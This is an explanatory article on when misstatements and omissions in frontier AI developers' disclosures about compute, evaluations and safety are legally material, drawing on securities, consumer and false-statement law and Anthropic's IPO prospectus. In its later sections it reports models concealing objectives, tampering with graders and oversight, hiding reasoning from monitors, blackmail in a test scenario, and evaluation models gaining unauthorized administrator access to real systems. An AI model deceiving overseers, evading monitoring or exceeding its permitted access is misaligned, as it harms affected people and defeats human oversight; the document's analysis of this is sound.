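# Material misreporting and omission in frontier AI developers' disclosures about training, evaluations and compute

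## What AI developers disclose and how a disclosure can mislead

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They publish or file documents about how they trained a model, how they tested it and how much computing power they used, and these documents are the source of most of what outsiders know about those subjects. Customers use them to choose products, investors use them to value shares, and regulators in California and the European Union use them to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Lawyers call a mistake in such a document material when it is important enough to matter to the decision of someone relying on it. How important it must be depends on which law applies.

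### The documents and their readers

The best-known document is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. It usually appears alongside an announcement with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that different developers' models all attempt. Both are public, and the scores are also used to assess AI companies as investments. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, rated Anthropic 9.0 for "moat durability", meaning how well the business can hold off competitors, and cited the company's lead on a coding benchmark.

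A frontier AI framework is more general and describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, including future ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires and the public summary that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for. In it, OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyber attacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. The public can compare later system cards with those tiers. OpenAI also keeps an older Preparedness Framework, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check which document a claim refers to.

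Some disclosures go only to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says that in California a sufficiently complete system card also serves as the public report the law requires. It says large developers also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements; the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and keeps them confidential. The same office receives reports of serious safety incidents. Under the statute's text as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the state may pass these reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

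Confidential reporting matters because developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, before or without releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report on these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, partly in public system cards and partly in private periodic reports to regulators.

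Investors get a prospectus before a company lists its shares, and annual and quarterly reports afterwards. Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 1 June. It published the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public in June.

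A prospectus covers some of the same ground as a system card, but it reports computing power as money. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, cited an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and another worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI arm. Investors need such figures to judge whether Anthropic can pay, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from them about how much computation went into a particular model, because the same chips are also used to answer customers' requests.

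Anthropic's IPO prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Those admissions bear on every system card the company publishes, but few customers would look for them in a share offering. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, which is roughly what one should expect, since its legal purpose is to inform buyers of shares.

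### Compute, evaluations, checkpoints and harnesses

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes fine-tuning and other later modifications as well as the first long training run, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53*.

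An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under stated conditions. A tester might give a model 100 bugs from real software projects and count how many of its fixes pass hidden tests.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints saved a month apart may behave quite differently, even if both end up under the same product name. The reporting template *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore includes a question about whether the evaluators tested the version that the developer released or a different one.

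The harness is the software around a model during an evaluation, including its tools, its memory and the number of attempts it gets. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time in one attempt will solve it about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) if it gets five independent attempts and only one has to succeed. Both figures are accurate, but they look like the scores of two very different models if the number of attempts is left out.

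### Six ways a disclosure can fail

All the examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | The statement is false when the developer makes it. | A developer reports 8 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute; its own logs add up to 1.3 × 10²⁶. |
| Half-truth | The statement is literally true but leaves out a fact the reader needs to understand it. | A developer writes that outside experts tested the model before release; they had it for one afternoon. |
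| Pure omission | The developer is silent on a subject about which it has said nothing. | A developer learns that its model can write working malware and publishes a system card with no section on cyber attacks. |
| Selective reporting | The developer presents the best of several results as if it were the only one. | A developer runs eight versions of a test, scores between 58 and 72, and announces 72. |
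| Stale statement | The statement was true, and later events made it false. | A developer correctly writes in March that its model fails a virology test; further training in June gets it past the pass mark, and the March text stays up. |
| Overstated conclusion | The evidence is real but too weak for the claim. | A model fails 40 hacking tasks out of 40, and its developer concludes that it cannot hack. |

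These categories can overlap. Selective reporting is often a half-truth, and a half-truth about compute can be hard to tell from a misstatement. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. If it writes that the first run took 9 × 10²⁵, the sentence is accurate but leads readers to believe that the model is below California's threshold, which the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds. If it gives 9 × 10²⁵ as "training compute", the sentence is false under the law, which also counts fine-tuning.

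Selection alone can raise a reported score by several points. If the model in the table really answers 65% of such questions correctly and each version of the test has 100 fresh questions, chance scatters the individual scores with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points (the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 100). The best of eight such scores will on average be close to 72. A developer that publishes only that score gains about seven points without improving the model, even though the published figure is accurate. *Evaluation Cards* calls unreported tests a "file-drawer" risk, after the place where researchers leave results they would rather not publish.

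Disclosures can become outdated, which raises the question of when a developer should correct them. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will consider none necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception makes practical sense, but it may leave an outdated report in place for a model that people still use.

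A disclosure can also mislead by drawing a conclusion stronger than its evidence supports. If a model fails in 40 out of 40 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, assuming the tasks are alike and the attempts independent. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times, and a better harness could raise it further. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its framework, where it treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. A lower bound cannot by itself exclude anything above it, so the two positions are consistent only if something besides the test results supports the conclusion. OpenAI names safety margins, expert attempts to break the model and, in some cases, outside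 evaluators. Readers need to know how much these add to judge the published conclusion.

### False statements and what their authors knew

The table compares documents with the facts and does not cover what their authors knew. In the earlier example, a developer reported 8 × 10²⁵ operations when its logs recorded 1.3 × 10²⁶. That statement is equally false whether an engineer copied the total from the wrong spreadsheet, a manager left out the fine-tuning because she thought the definition excluded it, or an executive knew the threshold and chose a figure below it.

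The legal consequences can differ greatly. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the state's ban on false or misleading statements by exempting those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. To qualify, the manager would have to show both that she acted in good faith and that her reading of the definition was reasonable. The evidence needed also differs. Logs can show that the number was wrong, but showing what the executive knew takes emails, drafts or a witness.

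Judgements are harder to assess than factual claims. A developer that declares a model safe enough to release makes a claim about the model and also reports its own opinion. That opinion can be sincere and wrong. The developer can also claim confidence it does not have, and if the model happens to be safe, no accident will expose the misreporting.

### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Developers keep most of the materials that would settle these questions. Among them are the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone with a copy test it in any way they like. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires several people to approve access, and restricts even the use of such models to authorized staff. It has good reason to, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, but these controls also prevent outsiders from repeating a test on the checkpoint that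 produced a published score. Customers can put questions to a released model over the internet, but they cannot see the training logs, count unreported test runs, or check the cluster records that show which chips were used for which model and for how long.

Published accounts reveal little about training data. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" together with purchased, user-contributed and internally generated data. The Stanford team reasonably awarded Anthropic the point for disclosing how it acquires data, but such a general description gives an outsider hardly anything to test.

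That point counted towards an annual index in which researchers score developers out of 100 for openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of its indicators and added companies. But some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ operations in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Developers publish many evaluations, but usually with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which would show whether the model had already seen the questions. A high score on the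 index does not rule out misreporting, because the index rewards companies for disclosing information and does not certify that the information is accurate.

Omissions are hard to notice when disclosures follow no standard form. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. A prospectus does follow a standard form, so the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, could see at once that a number of financial figures were blank. Sometimes the whole document is missing or late, as Stanford University (2025) observed of Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

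Developers may also redact parts of what the law makes them publish. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists the permitted grounds in California as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects one of these legitimate interests or hides something embarrassing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets, but also describes how little the public and policymakers know about how most advanced models are developed, evaluated and used inside companies.

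Regulators see more than the public does, but mostly what developers choose to write down for them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a predecessor of SB 53 that would have required annual audits by independent assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 passed without that requirement. Securities regulators don't promise to verify what developers disclose either. The SEC reviews a prospectus before the shares go on sale, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the customary warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged its "accuracy or adequacy". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard (2025)* that enforcement in California will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

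## Tests of materiality in securities, consumer and false-statement law

Each American law against false statements protects a particular audience, so the same wrong figure for training compute can be decisive for a regulator but trivial for a shareholder. The laws also differ on what the speaker must have known and whether staying silent can violate them.

| Law | Whose decision counts | What the speaker must have known | Whether silence alone is enough |
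|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 (any purchase or sale of shares) | A reasonable investor's | Intent to deceive; lower courts also accept recklessness | No |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act (the registration statement for a public offering) | A reasonable investor's | Nothing, where the company itself is the defendant | Yes, if securities rules required the fact |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (advertising and trade) | A reasonable consumer's | Nothing | Not as deception, though it may be an unfair practice |
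| 18 U.S.C. 1001 (statements to the federal government) | That of the official or body addressed | That the statement was false and the conduct unlawful | Only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose and actively concealed the fact |
| False Claims Act (bills to the federal government) | The government's, as the one paying | The truth, or enough to make ignorance deliberate or reckless | Unsettled |

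Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 and Section 11, and the SEC brings its own cases under Rule 10b-5 and related provisions. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce Section 5. Whistleblowers can bring False Claims Act suits on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

### The reasonable investor

Courts still use the definition of materiality from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a takeover. A shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document a company sends its shareholders before a vote, left out facts about how far the buyer already controlled TSC. The appeals court had counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important as material. The Supreme Court thought that bar too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact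 important. It also expressed this as a substantial likelihood that disclosure would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Justice Marshall feared that under the looser test managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The same concern applies to AI developers' system cards, because a single result can be hard to find in a 200-page document.

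The total mix includes what investors can learn elsewhere. If a developer leaves a bad test result out of its prospectus but has already published it in a system card that analysts read, the omission may change the mix very little. Omitting a result that exists only in an internal memo could change it more.

Much of what a developer knows about its models concerns things that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. Basic Inc. had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court rejected its argument that such talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure.

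Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Internal tests suggest a 5% chance that it will have to withdraw its main model, which would cost $200 billion. It also faces a 90% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected loss is $10 billion from the withdrawal, or 2% of the company's value, and $90 million from the fine, or about 0.02%, so the withdrawal matters far more even though it is less likely. However, the Court didn't prescribe this multiplication or set a cut-off, so the 2% figure supports a finding of materiality but doesn't settle the question.

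A materiality test built around investors' choices will tend to undercount the largest risks. Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if the company's AI killed everyone, as thezvi remarks, so an investor choosing between them has no financial reason to weigh that outcome, whatever its magnitude.

Evaluations often end inconclusively, but an inconclusive result may still be material, even if a developer is tempted to treat it as no result. The closest precedent is *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx's cold remedy, Zicam, brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors and researchers had told the company of patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, while the company was forecasting revenue growth of 50% and later 80%. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court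 unanimously rejected that cut-off. It reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so investors may reasonably care about it too. It added that a company need not disclose every complaint, and that the importance of the reports depends on their source, content and context.

Suppose an AI developer asks 40 volunteers without laboratory training to plan a dangerous procedure, half of them with its model's help. Four of the 20 with help succeed, as does one of the 20 without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After *Matrixx*, the developer could not defend its silence solely because the result was not statistically significant. A court would also consider how closely the task resembled a real attack, how many other tests had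 similar results, and above all what the developer had told investors. If it had told them that testing found no sign that the model helps novices, it would be hard to justify omitting the four successes.

### Opinions about safety

Developers often state their most important safety conclusions as beliefs. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere belief is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an investor who reads it in a formal document will assume the company had a reasonable basis for it. If the company had consulted no lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite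 view, omitting that fact could make the opinion misleading.

The Court did not treat every undisclosed doubt as a violation. Its example was a junior lawyer who questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to scientific evidence in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi had publicly expressed optimism about US approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without telling investors that the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly criticized its trials, in which patients knew which treatment they were getting. The investors lost, partly because the court expected sophisticated buyers to know that companies and regulators argue about trial design. A developer that says it is confident in a model's safety may similarly be allowed to leave out an outside tester's objections to its methods.

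Anthropic, for example, said in its risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that it did not believe they posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability. The risk report is not a registration statement, so *Omnicare* applies only by analogy. Because Anthropic admitted the errors, a challenge would have to target the basis for that belief. The statement would be misleading if nobody had worked out how each error affected the test results, or if the staff who did so had concluded that one error invalidated a key test. One engineer's dissent would probably not be enough to make it misleading. An outsider can't tell which of these situations applies, and the Supreme Court conceded that investors will find it difficult to identify the missing facts.

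### Silence

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he had dessert and makes a pure omission if he tells them nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, due to take effect in 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss how the limit might affect demand for its storage. Its shares fell about 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage. Investors argued that SEC rules on known trends had required a warning.

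This gives a listed developer an incentive to say less. If its annual report says that its models "undergo testing for biological risks", investors can sue over a failed test that the report omitted. If the report never mentions biology, a private suit under this part of the rule will probably fail, even if SEC rules required disclosure. The SEC can still act against a company that ignores its disclosure rules.

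Registration statements are different, as the Court pointed out, because Section 11 covers a failure to state a material fact that the rules require. A company going public must describe the material factors that make its shares risky, along with known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors in an early draft of its prospectus that new model releases drive customer usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them. Given that link, a developer that knew before its offering that its next model had failed a safety test and would miss its release date could have to disclose this, even if it had never mentioned the test.

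### Small errors and vague promises

*Staff Accounting Bulletin 99* (1999), which is guidance from SEC staff, covers companies' practice of ignoring errors under 5%. It allows a percentage threshold as a first step in assessing materiality, but not as a substitute for considering the error's effects. A small misstatement can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with regulation or conceals an unlawful transaction. The bulletin does not bind courts, though judges often follow it.

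A small error in reported costs could turn a loss like Anthropic's in the third quarter into a profit. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. A hypothetical $570 million understatement of costs would therefore erase the loss, though it would equal only 3.4% of revenue. Compute is the obvious place for such an error because *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the fall from a second-quarter profit of $974 million to computing capacity that the company rented for short periods.

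The same reasoning applies to operations. If a developer used 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and reported 9.9 × 10²⁵, the reported figure would be only 2% too low, but it would put the model below California's threshold. The effect on regulatory compliance is one of the factors in the bulletin. The error would matter to the regulator, but it might not matter to an investor if complying with the state's law would cost very little for a company of that size.

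Lawyers call a statement puffery when it is too vague for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York found that a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance were puffery, although regulators later found serious compliance failures. Safety claims can fall outside this category when a company ties them to facts. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia in 2010, a federal judge allowed shareholders to sue over the company's statements about its safety record, which included published injury rates.

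Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a promise on the day of the listing that falls between these cases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". No one can measure "confidence", which suggests puffery. But he also said that he was speaking "unequivocally", and whether a company paces training and deployment is a question of fact. If Anthropic had already fixed a release date regardless of test results, the promise would have misrepresented its intentions. A change of mind a year later would not by itself make the original statement false.

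Investors would also have to read the promise alongside the prospectus. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic says there that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does. This is compatible with the promise, because a company can delay one unsafe model without slowing its research in general. But the prospectus makes it harder for a shareholder to claim they understood the promise as a commitment to slow down even if Anthropic's competitors did not.

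### Consumers

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception*, a 1983 letter to Congress, defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the claim from the point of view of a reasonable member of that group. It would therefore assume more expertise when judging a benchmark score in an advertisement for programmers than when judging the same score in a television commercial.

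This test is easier to meet than the investor's. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety, cost or performance are material, so a developer that advertises a score of 90% would have to show that customers didn't care about it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone suffered a loss. It also expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. If a developer announces that its model is "the safest on the market" without comparing it with any other, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive even if it is true.

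The FTC treated silence differently in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver when someone opened the fuel cap. The manufacturer had known about the danger for years and had not warned owners adequately. The commissioners did not find this deceptive, because sellers say nothing about countless things and consumers may have no particular belief about them. They found it unfair, a separate category that requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A developer that kept quiet about a dangerous defect in a chatbot could face the same analysis, but silence about an unflattering benchmark score would rarely cause enough injury.

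Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state consumer laws often let them bring similar claims. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action by subscribers to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They allege, but have not proven, that plans sold as giving five and 20 times the usage of cheaper subscriptions provide far less. If they are right, materiality should be easy to show, since the plans are named for these multiples and customers pay more to get them. Few statements about how a model was trained or tested describe so directly what a customer is buying.

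### Statements to the government

18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The usual definition of materiality comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988), an immigration case about a man who had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for a visa and later for citizenship. The Supreme Court asked whether a statement has a "natural tendency to influence", or is capable of influencing, the decision of the body that receives it. The government need not show that the truth would have changed the outcome. Even so, the Court concluded that the false birth details in Kungys's case did not meet the test.

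*United States v. Gaudin* (1995), about false paperwork for federally insured home loans, established that a jury must decide whether a statement was material. The Court divided the question into what the defendant said, what decision the agency was trying to make, and whether the statement was material to that decision. The second part could be difficult to apply to AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Suppose a developer gives the center an earlier checkpoint of a model but says it is the version about to go on sale. If the center is deciding whether to warn other agencies about the model, the lie could obviously influence that decision, even if staff recognize it as false. If the center is testing the model only to improve its own methods, a prosecutor would find it harder to identify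 which decision was at stake.

Withholding information from the government is not usually a crime under this statute unless another law required the person to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official, because it found no clear legal duty to disclose what he had left out. He had asked ethics officers whether he could go on a golf trip with a lobbyist and had not told them everything about the lobbyist's business with his agency. Specific reporting duties are therefore important, and for frontier models they come mostly from states and the European Union, which have their own rules on false statements. The federal statute does not ordinarily cover a report to a California agency.

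Developers that sell to federal agencies also have to consider the False Claims Act, which can cost a contractor three times the government's loss. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a clinic that billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision. The Supreme Court accepted that a bill can be a half-truth if it describes a service but leaves out a violation of an important requirement. It also called the materiality standard "demanding". Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make a violation material, and if the government knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

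The *Escobar* test therefore depends more on the customer's conduct than the *Kungys* test does. If an agency requires a model to pass a security evaluation and the developer bills for a different checkpoint that never took it, the claim looks strong. It weakens considerably if the agency's engineers find out and the agency keeps paying. The government has applied the Act to technical standards before. In 2025 the defence contractor Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in Pentagon contracts. A former Raytheon engineering director had brought the case.

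### Cases over false AI claims

US agencies have punished companies for false statements about AI, though the cases have mostly involved small companies and fairly crude falsehoods. The SEC orders against Delphia (2024) and Presto Automation (2025) and the FTC order against Workado (2025) are among the clearest examples.

| Company | Statement | What the agency alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
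| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to help choose investments. | It had not built that capability. | A $225,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a listed maker of restaurant technology | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. | The vast majority of orders needed human help. | An order against further violations, with no fine |
| Workado, a seller of software to detect AI-written text | Its detector was 98% accurate and had learned from a wide range of texts. | The detector suited academic writing, and an independent test on general text found 53% accuracy. | A ban on unsupported accuracy claims, notices to customers and compliance reports |

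Workado's case is the closest to a dispute over a frontier model, because it involved both an evaluation score and a description of training data. Customers paid for a detector advertised as 98% accurate and got one that was 53% accurate, barely better than the 50% that guessing would achieve on a test where half the texts are machine-written. The FTC could make this comparison without access to the company's servers. Presto's case is the better example of a half-truth, because its machines did take orders but the company did not disclose that people in other countries were correcting their mistakes.

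All three companies settled, so no court decided whether their statements were material, though it was easy to see that they were. A frontier developer that reports a score of 72% has normally obtained it under some conditions, so a dispute would be about the harness, the number of attempts or the choice of checkpoint. An agency would have to persuade a court that the undisclosed condition mattered to the audience, not just to testing specialists.

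### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement is the fullest account a frontier developer has given of its problems under a law that punishes omissions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". According to The Indian Express, Anthropic called a model's potential to know that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety in the draft that Reuters reviewed.

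According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic said that AI models, including its own, had already tried to interfere with the mechanisms that grade or oversee them, and that models assigned to assess other models had misbehaved too. It also conceded that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. These admissions are useful to readers of its system cards because a model that tampers with its grader can get a better safety score than it deserves, but they don't show which published scores, if any, this affected.

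The most detailed incident concerns cybersecurity evaluations in which four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. According to IBTimes UK, an outside evaluation partner's configuration error left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions indicated that they had no access. The sessions involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. One early model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had notified those affected and suspended some evaluations and higher-risk training. Its investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. That finding is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and *Omnicare* suggests that an investor could fairly ask who investigated and what they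 could see.

Companies can face liability for describing a past event as a future possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, because it had presented data security failures as a risk when it had already discovered one in its Google+ social network. Investors could try a similar claim against Anthropic over its warning about blackmail. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company warned that future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail" and said it was not alleging that Claude currently does so. In 2025 it had reported in the Claude 4 system card that Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in an invented test scenario. The claim would probably fail, because the earlier finding was widely publicized and so was part of the total mix of information, and because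 a model's conduct in a contrived test differs from its conduct with customers. The company would face much greater legal risk if it had left a similar result unpublished.

A few days after the listing, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. This may point to a material omission, but the prospectus had already disclosed that models conceal their behaviour. To show that something material was missing, investors would need to establish which Anthropic models did this, when the company knew, and whether the problem was serious enough to threaten a release.

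The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic, in an amendment of 2 November, put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Earlier figures were lower. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, counted around $450 billion in cloud agreements, including $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", while thezvi put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The totals cover different sets of contracts at different dates, so the gap between them is not evidence of misreporting.

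The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express, although Anthropic had said in a blog post that safety accounted for 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The general rules for registration statements don't require a company to disclose a separate safety budget. Investors could argue that a company that presents itself as safety-minded tells a half-truth if it omits the figure. That argument is weak because the 6% figure was already public, though a single week chosen by the company is limited evidence of what it normally spends.

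Investors may have trouble using Section 11 even if they find a serious error. The Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show that their shares were registered under the statement they are challenging. According to The Tech Portal, about 3.6 billion Anthropic shares were eligible for sale before the usual 180-day lock-up ended, and employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the Nasdaq that day may have no way of knowing whether the seller was an employee or a fund that had bought in the offering.

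The damages formula is a further obstacle because it starts from the price paid, capped at the offering price of $83. The shares traded at $82.78 on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. At that price, an investor who had bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down $28.72 a share but could have claimed at most 22 cents. Anthropic could reduce even that by showing that the fall had another cause, such as the broader sell-off in technology shares that The Straits Times describes. The larger loss might count under Rule 10b-5, but the investor would have to prove intent or recklessness.

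A coalition of advocacy organizations is also suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Proving that a model is dangerous would not alone prove that its developer misreported anything. Anthropic says in its prospectus that advanced AI could be catastrophic. That disclosure is a reasonable defence to a claim that it hid the danger, but it could count against Anthropic in a case about whether it knew of the danger.

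### Other developers' filings

The same misleading evaluation could be material in Anthropic's disclosures and immaterial in Alphabet's, because a mistake about one model has to be much larger to alter the total mix of information about a company that also earns money from advertising or rockets. Anthropic is the first company to go public whose main business is frontier models. The Straits Times calls it the first frontier AI company to go public, but xAI's owner, SpaceX, went public earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and Alphabet and Meta have filed annual reports for years.

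OpenAI's listing was still only a possibility on 20 November, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). Rule 10b-5 still applies when a private company sells shares, so OpenAI can't lawfully mislead investors in its funding rounds, but the public doesn't see what it tells them. Some facts about private developers appear in filings by their investors, suppliers and customers. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found 999 documents in the SEC's database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, more than three months before the company's own prospectus became public.

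## What frontier AI laws require and prohibit

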